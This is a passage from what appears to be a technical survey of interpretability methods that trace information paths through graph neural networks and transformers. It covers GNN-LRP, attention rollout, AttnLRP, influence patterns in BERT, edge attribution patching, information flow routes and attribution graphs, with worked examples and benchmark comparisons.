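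### Negation, sarcasm and film stars

Schnake and colleagues used GNN-LRP, which assigns a relevance score to each walk, to study their sentiment classifier. The classifier is a two-layer GNN trained on sentences from film reviews and their syntax trees. Schnake and colleagues present it as a demonstration, not as a competitor to the best systems of the time.

In one sentence containing both praise and criticism, the relevant walks linked "the best movies" to a positive verdict and "boring pictures" to a negative one. Schnake and colleagues compared the GNN with a bag-of-words model, which adds up evidence from individual words and is equivalent to a GNN with no layers. The bag-of-words model counted "like" as positive despite the preceding "didn't", whereas the GNN treated the two words together as negative. Scores for single words would also show that the verdict on "like" had changed,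 but the walks show that the change came from its connection to "didn't".

GNN-LRP also helped to explain mistakes. The GNN classified a sarcastic sentence as positive because short walks such as "more entertained" dominated the prediction. The network had only two layers, so information could travel across at most two grammatical links, and it had little chance of detecting sarcasm that depended on words further apart. In another sentence that it classified as positive, the GNN treated "Hugh Grant" as positive evidence and "Sandra Bullock" as negative evidence, with no good reason for either.

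Schnake and colleagues averaged the relevance of each walk over the whole dataset so that they didn't have to inspect sentences one by one. The most positive walks included "solidly", "wonderfully" and the name "lewis", and the most negative included "vulgar", "dead weight" and "no more". The presence of "lewis" shows that searching this way can reveal a bias nobody had thought to look for. But a few sentences can make an average high, and they don't report how often each walk occurs. The biases towards names also involve individual people, so simpler word scores might have found them too.

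These examples show the kinds of error that walks can expose, but not how common the errors are. Changing the actors' names and running the model again would test the bias directly. GNN-LRP did only slightly better than word scores on the node-flipping test for this model, so the main advantage of walks here is that they show which words the model combined.

### Reasoning or counting?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, tested whether GNNs that answer questions from knowledge graphs reason step by step along paths of edges. They studied KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN, three systems that combine a language model with a GNN. For each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, these systems extract a small graph of related concepts from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. The GNN scores the graph, the language model scores the text, and the system combines the evidence.

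Wang and colleagues first retrained the three systems with a pruning method that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, and accuracy didn't fall. In all three systems, the method could remove almost all the weights that process the initial node vectors, which describe what the concepts are. In QA-GNN, the weights that encode the types of edges and nodes were much harder to remove.

They then built a replacement, the Graph Soft Counter, that ignores what the concepts are. It works as follows:

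1. A small network gives each edge a value between 0 and 1. Its only inputs are the type of relation and whether each end belongs to the question, the answer or another category.
2. Each node starts at 0. In the first layer, it adds up the values of the edges that lead to it.
3. In the second layer, each edge adds its sender's total to its own value, and the nodes add up their incoming edges again.
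4. The total at a node that represents the whole question is the graph's score. The system adds this to the language model's score.

Suppose two edges worth 0.1 each connect the question node to two concepts, and three other edges, worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, lead to those concepts. The score is 0.2 + 2.1 = 2.3. Another answer whose graph has the same edges plus one more worth 0.9 would score 3.2, regardless of which concepts that edge joins.

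Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler version that counts how often each combination of relation and node types occurs and feeds the counts to a small network. The table gives test accuracy on two question sets, using the same language model for all results. The CommonsenseQA figures come from a test split that researchers made themselves, because the official answers aren't public.

| System | CommonsenseQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
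| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model alone | 68.7 | 64.8 |
| With KagNet | 69.0 | not reported |
| With MHGRN | 71.1 | 66.9 |
| With QA-GNN | 73.4 | 67.8 |
| With plain counts, up to two steps | 74.1 | not reported |
| With Graph Soft Counter | 74.5 | 70.3 |

The Graph Soft Counter has about 3,000 trainable parameters, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph module. Its lead over QA-GNN on CommonsenseQA is only about as large as the variation between QA-GNN's training runs, but matching the larger systems is enough to show that these questions don't require their complexity. The counter did best using only the concepts mentioned in the question and the answer, without retrieving others.

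This doesn't prove that the original GNNs count. Two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways, and a pruned network may work differently from the original. Wang and colleagues also compared which questions each system answered correctly, and the counter's correct answers overlapped more with those of the other GNNs than with those of the language model alone. But two training runs of the counter shared only 69% of their correct answers, so the overlaps are a noisy measure. They cautiously write that existing GNNs may only carry out simple reasoning such as counting.

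The result is still a reason to be careful with path explanations. If a counter uses the path "bird → capable of → fly", it would give the same score to any other "capable of" edge between the same types of node. The path would correctly show where the score came from, but a reader would probably assume that the model had used the fact that birds can fly. Checking that assumption requires a different test, such as swapping the concepts while keeping the edge types.

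None of these studies ran the same test on the WikiHop model, but an experiment by De Cao and colleagues suggests a similar conclusion. When they connected all the mentions without distinguishing edge types, accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 62.4% without a GNN and 65.1% for the full model. Much of the GNN's benefit there also came from the edge types.

### Where GNNs are still used

By 2021, larger language models were competitive with these combined systems. On the official CommonsenseQA test, UnifiedQA, a language model with 11 billion parameters, scored 79.1%, while the Graph Soft Counter with a language model about one-thirtieth the size scored 76.2%. On OpenBookQA, where both received relevant science facts as extra text, the smaller system scored higher.

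GNNs are still used to search knowledge graphs for language models, as in GNN-RAG (2025). Wang and colleagues' experiment would be useful to repeat on such systems. If a simple counter proposed equally good candidate answers, the GNN's accuracy would not be evidence that it reasons along the graph's paths.

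## Can walks between tokens be scored in a transformer?

A transformer works like a GNN on a fully connected graph of tokens, so GNN-LRP's approach could score walks between tokens, given a suitable rule for passing relevance backwards. Such rules now exist for large language models, but researchers have mainly used them to score single tokens. Scoring walks is difficult because there are so many of them and because the model computes the attention weights from the tokens.

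### The number of walks and the cost of a search

A 128-token text in a 12-layer model has 128¹³ walks, or about 2.5 × 10²⁷. An attention layer also has several heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights. With 12 heads in every layer, counting walks through different heads separately raises the number to about 2 × 10⁴⁰.

In models that write text from left to right, a causal mask blocks messages from later tokens, so a walk can only stay in place or move forwards. For M tokens and L layers, this leaves

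number of walks = (M + L)! / [(L + 1)! · (M − 1)!]

With a causal mask, 128 tokens and 12 layers give about 7 × 10¹⁷ walks, roughly three billion times fewer than without the mask. About 7 × 10¹⁶ of these end at the last token, where the model predicts the next word. GNN-LRP needs a backward pass for each walk, so scoring only the walks that end there would take about two million years at a thousand passes per second.

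AMP-ave, the approximate search for the top walks, takes time proportional to LM²N², where N is the number of neurons per token. Its memory use grows with L times the square of M or N, whichever is larger.

| | Short text | Long text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers (L) | 12 | 32 |
| Tokens (M) | 128 | 100,000 |
| Neurons per token (N) | 768 | 4,096 |
| Operations, LM²N² | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 5.4 × 10¹⁸ |
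| Numbers to store | 7 × 10⁶ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ |

These figures ignore constant factors and assume that a valid rule for the transformer exists. A processor performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would finish the first search almost instantly but need about 90 minutes for the second. Visiting only the edges that exist would save little time, because even a causal mask removes only about half of the possible edges.

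The bound is probably pessimistic, though. Because the shares in the GCN rule are products of separate factors, software can sum over the neurons by matrix multiplication before it compares tokens, which takes about L(M²N + MN²) operations. That comes to 10⁹ for the short text and 10¹⁵ for the long one, roughly as many as a single run of the model. So for texts of moderate length, finding a good rule is harder than doing the computation.

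### What the rule has to provide

Xiong and colleagues say that their search works only if relevance passes backwards in the form r(J) = T(J,K) · r(K). The matrix T(J,K) must depend only on the layer and nodes J and K, not on the rest of the walk. Its entries don't have to add up to 1.

Two parts of a transformer fit this form easily. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so relevance that passes through it stays on the same token. A residual connection, which adds a token's old vector to the new one, works like a self-loop.

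The attention weights are harder because each one also depends on every other token that could receive attention. Normalisation layers, which rescale each token's vector to a standard size, also need a rule. The methods below differ mainly in how they treat these two parts.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

The simplest approach uses only the attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average them over the heads and give the residual connection half of the total:

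A = 0.5 · W + 0.5 · I

rollout = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

Attention rollout scores walks between tokens but gives only their sums. In each layer, it combines the matrix of attention weights W, which has a row for each receiving token, with the identity matrix I, which connects every token to itself with a weight of 1. Multiplying the combined matrices across layers adds up all the walks between two tokens, where each walk counts as the product of its weights.

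Attention flow uses the same weights as edge capacities and computes the largest flow between two tokens. A single path can carry only as much as the edge with the smallest capacity, and paths that share an edge also share its capacity.

Suppose a two-layer model makes its prediction at "good". In the second layer, "good" has a weight of 0.6 to itself and 0.2 to each of the other two words. The table multiplies these weights by invented first-layer weights.

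| Starting word | Through "good" | Through "very" | Through "not" | Rollout | Flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.7 |
| good | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.2 × 0 | 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.7 |
| very | 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.5 |

The rollout scores add up to 1, but they divide up attention rather than the model's output, so they are not conserved in the sense used for LRP. The flow scores add up to 1.9 and don't divide up anything. Neither method can give a negative score, so "not" looks like evidence for whatever the model predicted. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) adds that rollout gives the same scores whichever class the model favours.

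Both methods also ignore the feed-forward networks and the content of the messages. A message close to zero contributes very little even when its weight is large, as with the gates in semantic role labeling. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses the term "information flow" only for what the rollout matrices encode, not for changes in the model's vectors.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token, ranked the words by how much the prediction changed, and compared this ranking with each method's. For the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The improvement did not carry over to DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, fine-tuned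 for sentiment. There they compared the scores with input gradients, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

These models had no causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that with a mask, both methods are biased toward the first tokens of a text, because more tokens can attend to them. *AtMan* (2023) introduces a method that suppresses attention to chosen tokens, and compares it with an adapted version of rollout on a model that generates text. In question answering, the new method had an average precision of 73.7, compared with 23.1 for the adapted rollout.

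Attention flow also takes far more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema give its time as proportional to L²M⁴, compared with LM² for rollout. By these formulas, the short text above takes 4 × 10¹⁰ operations with attention flow and 2 × 10⁵ with rollout, and the long text takes 10²³ and 3 × 10¹¹.

### Holding the attention weights constant

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, bring LRP to transformers by treating each attention weight as a fixed number while relevance passes backwards. In their rule, token j is the receiver, p(i,j) is the weight it gives to token i, and x(i) is a number in token i's vector:

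R(i) = the sum over j of [x(i) · p(i,j) / Σ x(i′) · p(i′,j)] · R(j)

The sum in the denominator covers every token i′ that sends to j. This is the GCN rule with γ = 0 and attention weights in place of edge weights. It conserves relevance and has the form that Xiong and colleagues require.

Ali and colleagues also treat the scale factor in each normalisation layer as fixed. Without this change, gradient × input loses nearly all the relevance at these layers. Doubling a vector before normalisation hardly changes the result, so the gradient along the vector is almost zero. The fraction of relevance that gets through is 1 − V/(V + ε), where V is the variance of the values and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If V is 1 and ε is 10⁻⁶, about a millionth gets through.

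The user implements both rules by marking the fixed quantities as constants and then running gradient × input as usual. Ali and colleagues compared this method with others by node-flipping, which here means adding tokens or graph nodes to an empty input. The scores below are the average probability of the correct class, so higher is better. BACE is a dataset of molecules, which a graph transformer classified.

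| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Emotions in tweets | Molecules (BACE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.554 | 0.653 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 | 0.646 |
| Attention held constant | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 0.645 |
| Normalisation held constant | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 | 0.702 |
| Both held constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 | 0.707 |

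Most of the improvement comes from the normalisation rule. Holding only the attention weights constant helped on two of these datasets and barely changed or slightly lowered the score on the other two. The results support the combined method but give only weak evidence that the attention weights can be ignored.

Suppose the attention weights for "good" are 0.6 on itself, 0.2 on "very" and 0.2 on "not", and the three words have values of 4, 1 and −2. The messages are then 2.4, 0.2 and −0.4, so the output is 2.2. The rule treats the weights as fixed and gives "not" a relevance of −0.4, which implies that removing it would raise the output to 2.6. But the output actually rises to 3.25, because the other two weights grow to 0.75 and 0.25 so that they still add up to 1. The rule leaves out this change in the weights, so it doesn't count the part of the word's effect that came from taking attention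 away from "good".

### Sending relevance through the attention weights

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also assign relevance to the attention weights. Each message is a weight multiplied by a value, and their rule gives half of the message's relevance to each. The half that goes to the weights then passes back through the softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into weights that add up to 1:

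R(score i) = x(i) · [R(i) − s(i) · (sum of all R)]

Here x(i) is the raw score for token i, s(i) is the resulting weight, and R(i) is the relevance that this weight received. Relevance then passes from the raw scores to the tokens that produced them. For the normalisation layers, Achtibat and colleagues keep the rule of Ali and colleagues but derive it in a new way.

In the example, the weights receive 1.2, 0.1 and −0.2 (half of 2.4, 0.2 and −0.4), or 1.1 in total. If the raw scores are 1.1, 0 and 0, the rule passes on 0.59 for "good" and nothing for the other two, and a bias term absorbs the remaining 0.51. Achtibat and colleagues consider this correct because a softmax gives equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, and no token caused that part of the output. They report that most earlier variants, which strictly enforced conservation at this step, can become numerically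 unstable.

However, adding 1 to all three raw scores changes the relevances to 1.13, −0.12 and −0.42, even though the attention weights and the output stay the same. The relevances still add up to 0.59, but the evidence from "not" changes sign. AttnLRP therefore lacks implementation invariance at this step.

Achtibat and colleagues tested their method on much larger models than Ali and colleagues did. For LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, they removed tokens once starting with the most relevant and once starting with the least relevant, then measured the area between the two curves, where a larger area is better. For two other models, they measured how often the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer to a question.

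| Method | LLaMA 2, reviews | LLaMA 2, next word | Mixtral 8x7b, answers (%) | Flan-T5-XL, answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3 | 3 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 5 | 2 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91 | 94 |
| LRP with attention held constant | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50 | 91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96 | 94 |

Plain rollout did worse than random scores on LLaMA 2. AttnLRP had the best or joint-best score in every column, and its lead over the fixed-weight version was largest on Mixtral. Mixtral sends each token through a few of several "expert" networks, selected using another softmax. Fixing that softmax's output as well would leave out even more of what the model computes. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of Ali and colleagues' method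 applied LRP rules only in the attention blocks, not in the feed-forward networks, so some published comparisons may underrate the method.

The question-answering test assumes that the model relies only on the marked answer, an assumption Achtibat and colleagues admit is not entirely accurate. Neither the other test nor node-flipping can check the route that information took.

AttnLRP takes about as long as one backward pass, whereas deleting tokens one at a time takes a run of the model for each token. AttnLRP still needs a rule for every type of operation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the basic operations that automatic differentiation software records, so the user doesn't have to write rules for each new architecture.

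### From token scores to walks

Both LRP methods could score walks with little extra programming. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes AttnLRP as a chain of matrix products, one for each operation, and a single backward pass computes the whole chain. Between two layers, a user could keep the relevance of one token and set the rest to zero, as GNN-LRP does for nodes. Repeating this in every layer would give the score of one walk.

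Keeping a set of tokens instead of one would give the total for all walks within the set, as in sGNN-LRP. In a transformer, the set has to include the token where the model makes its prediction, because otherwise no walk in it reaches the output. If E is that token, the joint contribution of "not" and "good" is

R(not, good, E) − R(not, E) − R(good, E) + R(E)

This takes four backward passes for a text of any length and a model of any depth. It would let people answer many of their questions about a sentence without searching for individual walks.

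Searching for the top walks is riskier, because the rule of Ali and colleagues corresponds to γ = 0, the setting at which AMP-ave was inaccurate on GNNs. Achtibat and colleagues also use that setting for language models, because they saw no noise that a larger γ would need to suppress. A user would have to choose between the rule tested on language models and the one that makes the search reliable. On a small transformer, the user could check the search against an exhaustive one. With a causal mask, ten tokens and four layers, only 715 walks end at the last token.

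A step in a walk would also mean something different under each rule. With fixed attention weights, the score for the step from "not" to "good" covers only the content passed between them. With AttnLRP, it also includes the effect of "not" on how strongly "good" attends to each word. The AttnLRP score is more complete, but it doesn't show whether "not" contributed content or only reduced the attention on another word.

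Ali and colleagues' paper shares several authors with the GNN-LRP paper, but it reports scores for tokens and graph nodes, not for walks. Xiong and colleagues write that their search applies to any feed-forward network, though their main experiments are all on GNNs. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024), from the same group, explains predictions through logical relationships between features, such as "not" and "good" together. Totals over sets of tokens are a natural starting point for such explanations.

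### Influence patterns in BERT

In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) searched for paths through a transformer using gradients instead of LRP. BERT processes a whole sentence at once, without a causal mask. For sentences of about ten words and a six-layer model, they counted at least 10⁶ paths between tokens, and at least 10¹¹ if the paths also specify attention heads.

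They avoid listing these paths by grouping them into patterns. A pattern is a sequence of points that a path must pass through, and between those points the path can take any route. Its influence is the sum over all the paths it contains, and by the chain rule this equals a product of derivatives:

influence of [a, b, c] = (derivative of b with respect to a) × (derivative of c with respect to b)

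Lu and colleagues average this product over inputs that change gradually from a neutral sentence to the real one, as integrated gradients does. The search then works as follows:

1. Start with a pattern that contains only an input word and the output. It includes every path between them.
2. Try each token in the first layer as an additional point, and keep the one that gives the pattern the most influence.
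3. Do the same in each later layer, until the pattern specifies one token per layer.
4. Between each pair of neighbouring points, choose the attention head or the skip connection (another name for the residual connection) with the most influence.

With ten words, six layers and eight heads, the search compares about 60 tokens and 54 connections for each input word, instead of 10¹¹ paths. But because it is greedy, it can miss the best path. Suppose one first-layer token leads to two paths worth 2 each and another leads to a single path worth 3. The search chooses the first token because its total is 4, so it ends with a path worth 2 and misses the one worth 3. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the best result.

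The method was tested on grammar and sentiment. In the grammar tasks, BERT had to choose between forms such as "is" and "are", or between pronouns such as "himself" and "themselves". A pattern with one token per layer carried 22% to 33% of the total positive influence on the correct choice. When the search also chose the attention heads, the pattern still carried 14% to 21%, although it contained fewer than two in a million of all paths. In the sentiment task, which used a 12-layer model, the two shares were only 7% and 1%. Even in the easier grammar tasks, most of the positive influence travelled along paths that the explanation omits.

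About 75% of the connections in the final patterns were skip connections. In a six-layer model, that leaves one or two steps in which information passed through an attention head, so the path would be short. The high share of skip connections also suggests that attention rollout, which always gives the residual connection half of the weight, may underestimate how often information stays in place. When the search chose a head in the grammar tasks, it picked the one with the largest attention weight in 46% to 59% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a random choice.

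The patterns showed that BERT processed "not good" and "not bad" differently. In "not good", the influence of the two words reached the output separately, and "not" counted as negative by itself. In "not bad", the influence of "bad" passed through the position of "not" in a middle layer, and the combination counted as positive. Lu and colleagues suggest that BERT treats "not" as a negative word by default and as a negation only before a negative adjective. They base this on two sentences and say such findings are speculation and need more quantitative analysis.

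Lu and colleagues tested whether their patterns were sufficient by keeping only the tokens on the patterns with positive influence, setting all other vectors in each layer to zero and running the model again. Accuracy was between 96% and 100% on every task. Patterns of the same size built from attention weights gave 47% to 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. When Lu and colleagues' patterns also specified the attention heads, their accuracy fell to between 56% and 89%.

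In the first result, the full model was right 73% of the time on pronouns that must agree in gender, while the reduced model was right 99% of the time. An explanation that reproduced the model's behaviour would also reproduce its mistakes. But the search measures influence on the difference between the correct and the wrong answer, and the test keeps only patterns that favour the correct one. This is hindsight bias, as in erasure search, except that this search uses the right answer instead of the model's own. The patterns show that BERT contains routes sufficient for the right answer, but not that these routes determined its prediction.

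## How are paths traced in large language models now?

Researchers usually trace paths in large language models through nodes other than tokens, such as attention heads, whole layers or learned features, or they replace the model with a linear approximation that holds near one prompt. They also prune the resulting graph, sometimes to a few dozen nodes. The main methods combine these steps differently, and their graphs vary in how well they predict the effects of changes inside the model.

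### Patching one edge at a time

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for how a model performs a task. Its nodes are usually attention heads and feed-forward networks. Residual connections carry every output forward, so each component can receive information from all earlier ones. Each such link is an edge. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 11,611 edges, counting the input and output as nodes.

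This number doesn't depend on the length of the text, because the graph merges all token positions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, sums each component's score over the whole text. A path through such a circuit shows which components worked together, but not which words the information came from.

The most direct way to test an edge is activation patching, which needs two prompts. In a common task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A contrast prompt uses three different names, so no repeated name indicates the answer. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, then reruns the first with one component's output replaced by its output from the second, and measures how much the model's preference for "Mary" changes. Like GraphMask's learned baselines, the replacement values keep the model's inputs within their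 usual range.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) applied path patching, a more selective form of activation patching, to GPT-2 small. Path patching replaces a component's output only for chosen later components, and the rest of the model gets the original. The paper started with the attention heads that affect the model's output directly and worked backwards. Path patching tests the real model, so there is good reason to think its results are faithful, but testing every edge of GPT-2 small would take 11,611 runs for each pair of prompts.

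### Estimating all the edges from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every replacement at once. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) gives the score of the edge from component u to component v as

score(u→v) = [z′(u) − z(u)] · g(v)

Here z(u) is u's output on the original prompt, z′(u) is its output on the contrast prompt, and g(v) is the gradient of the chosen measure with respect to v's input. The user then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges the model has.

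The estimate is exact only if the model is linear between the two prompts. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with exact patching and found a weak match (R² = 0.27), with estimated effects about twice the real ones. The estimates can still be useful for finding circuits, since a rough ranking may be enough to choose edges.

A gradient can also miss an effect entirely. Suppose the measure rises from 0 to 1 as a component's output goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the output is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt, patching lowers the measure from 1 to 0. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

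*Have Faith in Faithfulness* reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the prompts, as integrated gradients does. With five points, at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, only the first has a slope of 1, so the average is 0.2 and the score is −0.6, closer to the true −1. More points would bring it closer. This version, EAP-IG, takes about m times as long with m points. It usually blends the token vectors of the two prompts rather than a single component's output.

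Another problem is that the user chooses the measure. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that if the same measure is later used to judge the circuit, the scores directly optimise for the test. Good results are then weaker evidence that the circuit would predict the model's behaviour in other respects.

### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, keep separate nodes for each token, so their graphs can show a route from one word to another. A node is a token's vector after an attention block or a feed-forward network. An edge is an attention link, a feed-forward network or a residual connection. Each node is the sum of the vectors that arrive along its edges, and the method scores an edge by how close its vector z is to the sum y:

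proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

importance(z, y) = proximity(z, y) / sum of the proximities of all edges into the node

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. In the earlier attention example, "good" received messages of 2.4 from itself, 0.2 from "very" and −0.4 from "not", which added up to 2.2. If we ignore the residual connection, the messages' proximities are 2.0, 0.2 and 0, so their importances are 0.91, 0.09 and 0. The graph would leave out "not", even though its message lowered the total.

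Finding the routes takes four steps:

1. Run the model once and store its internal values.
2. Start at the final vector from which the model predicts the next token.
3. Keep every incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold, such as 0.04.
4. Repeat this for the nodes those edges come from, until the routes reach the input.

The method needs one forward pass and no backward pass. Ferrando and Voita report 5 seconds for 50 examples of the Mary and John task, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automatic search that uses patching. They took the ACDC time from the ACDC paper, so hardware differences may account for part of the gap.

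The threshold applies to each edge rather than to the whole route. The search would keep three successive edges with an importance of 0.05 each, although the product of their importances is only 0.000125. But if 30 edges contribute equally to a node, each has an importance of about 0.033, and the search would discard them all. A route can therefore stop where the information comes from many tokens.

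On GPT-2 small, the routes included most of the heads that patching had found for the task, and others that were active on nearly every prompt. Ferrando and Voita removed most of these general-purpose heads by subtracting the results for contrast prompts. They also showed how much patching results depend on the contrast prompt. In a task where the model must complete a range of years with a later year, earlier researchers had used a contrast prompt ending in "01". The model still has to choose a larger number after "01", and the same heads remained important. With "00", the heads that compare numbers became less important.

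Because the method needs no contrast prompt, Ferrando and Voita could also study ordinary text. In Llama 2 7B, some heads generally attended to the previous token or merged pieces of words, while others were active mainly on code or on text in several languages. *The Same But Different* (2024) used both approaches and found that information flow routes tend to include more generic components and produce larger circuits than path patching.

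The routes meet the requirements for paths and tractability well. Their faithfulness is less certain because the method treats attention weights as constants and does not test the effect of changing an edge.

### How the methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare circuit-finding methods on the same models and tasks. They keep a fraction of the highest-scoring edges, replace everything outside the circuit with values from a contrast prompt, and measure how much of the model's original preference remains:

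f = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(full model) − m(empty)]

Here m is the model's preference for the original answer over the contrast answer. If m is 4 for the full model, −2 for the empty circuit and 2.5 for the chosen circuit, then f is 4.5/6 = 0.75. Mueller and colleagues repeat this for circuits of different sizes and compute the area between f and 1, which they call the circuit-model distance. Lower is better, and 0 means that circuits of every size reproduced the full model's preference.

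The first three columns below give the distance for the Mary and John task, and the last two for multiple-choice science questions.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5, 0.5B | Llama-3.1, 8B | Easy questions, Llama-3.1 | Hard questions, Llama-3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | not run |
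| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

EAP-IG was the best method on average. Exact patching takes too long on the larger models, and it did poorly on Qwen even though it measures each edge exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples. They also note that testing edges separately may not predict the effect of removing many together. Single deletions in GNNs have the same problem.

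Information flow routes did worse than random scores in three of the 11 combinations of model and task. The benchmark puts them at a disadvantage, though, because it tests what distinguishes two prompts, whereas the routes also include components the model needs for both. In a model trained to use a known circuit, the routes ranked the correct edges as well as EAP-IG did. Both methods got 0.71, compared with 0.44 for random scores. These results are evidence against using the routes to find task-specific circuits, but they don't show that the routes misidentify what contributed to a prediction overall.

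A circuit with a low distance is still only a set of edges, and as with GraphMask's open gates, a reader can join them into chains that carried no information. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Isolating Path Effects that tests whole chains. It changes the messages along one path from input to output and leaves other paths that share its edges unchanged. The circuits it found had a distance of 0.02 on GPT-2 small, as good as the best edge methods, but 0.57 on Qwen, where several edge methods reached 0.01 or 0.02. The method fits the requirement for paths better than edge scores do, but so far the evidence for its faithfulness comes mainly from one small model.

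Other entries in the same competition improved the selection of edges. One averaged the scores from several methods. Another resampled the training examples and discarded edges whose scores changed sign, because an edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others is an unreliable part of a general circuit.

Treating whole layers as nodes reduces the number of edges to test. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looks for a short sequence of layers sufficient to recall a fact about a person or place. To test layers 4 and 8, for example, the experimenter gives layer 4 the original token vector and passes its output directly to layer 8. The layers between them receive values from a contrast prompt. A greedy search builds the path by jumping each time to the latest layer that keeps the path valid. As the title indicates, retrieval is redundant,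 so a sufficient path may be only one of several the model uses.

### Learned features as nodes

A feed-forward neuron often responds to many unrelated things, and an attention head can have several functions, so a path between such components can be correct but hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a second network whose units, called features, more often correspond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or words that rhyme. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

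Their network, a cross-layer transcoder, learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward networks while keeping few features active at a time. A feature reads a token's vector at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. To explain a prediction, the user builds an attribution graph:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention weights, normalisation factors and active features.
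2. Replace each feed-forward output with the sum of the features' contributions. Add an error node for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. Hold the attention weights and normalisation factors constant, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear.
4. For each active feature and each output node, run a backward pass to find the edges that lead to it.
5. Prune the graph.

The nodes are features, input tokens, error nodes and possible output tokens. The edge from s to t has the score

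A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activity of s, and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all routes from s to t that go through attention heads and residual connections without passing through another feature. If a feature has an activity of 3 and the combined weight is 0.5, the edge contributes 1.5. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function, so relevance is conserved at each node, as long as the error nodes are included.

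An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To find the nodes that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into every node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence between nodes is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

As with the adjacency matrix of a GNN, each power of the matrix covers walks one step longer. One matrix inversion therefore adds up all the walks without listing them. But taking absolute values prevents opposing contributions from cancelling. If a feature receives 3 from one node and −3 from another, each node gets half the credit for the feature's influence, although their contributions add up to zero.

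By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

### The cost of a graph

The time to build a graph grows with the number of active features. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model released in October 2024, had about 235 active features per token. A complete graph for a ten-token prompt would take roughly 2,350 backward passes, one for each active feature. To reduce this number, the user can start at the output and compute edges only for the features with the most influence.

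Training the transcoder takes much more computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100, a graphics processor for AI work, for a model with 2 billion parameters and a transcoder with 2 million features. They estimate 3,844 hours for a model with 9 billion parameters and a transcoder with 5 million features. As with GraphMask, users train the transcoder once and can then explain many predictions.

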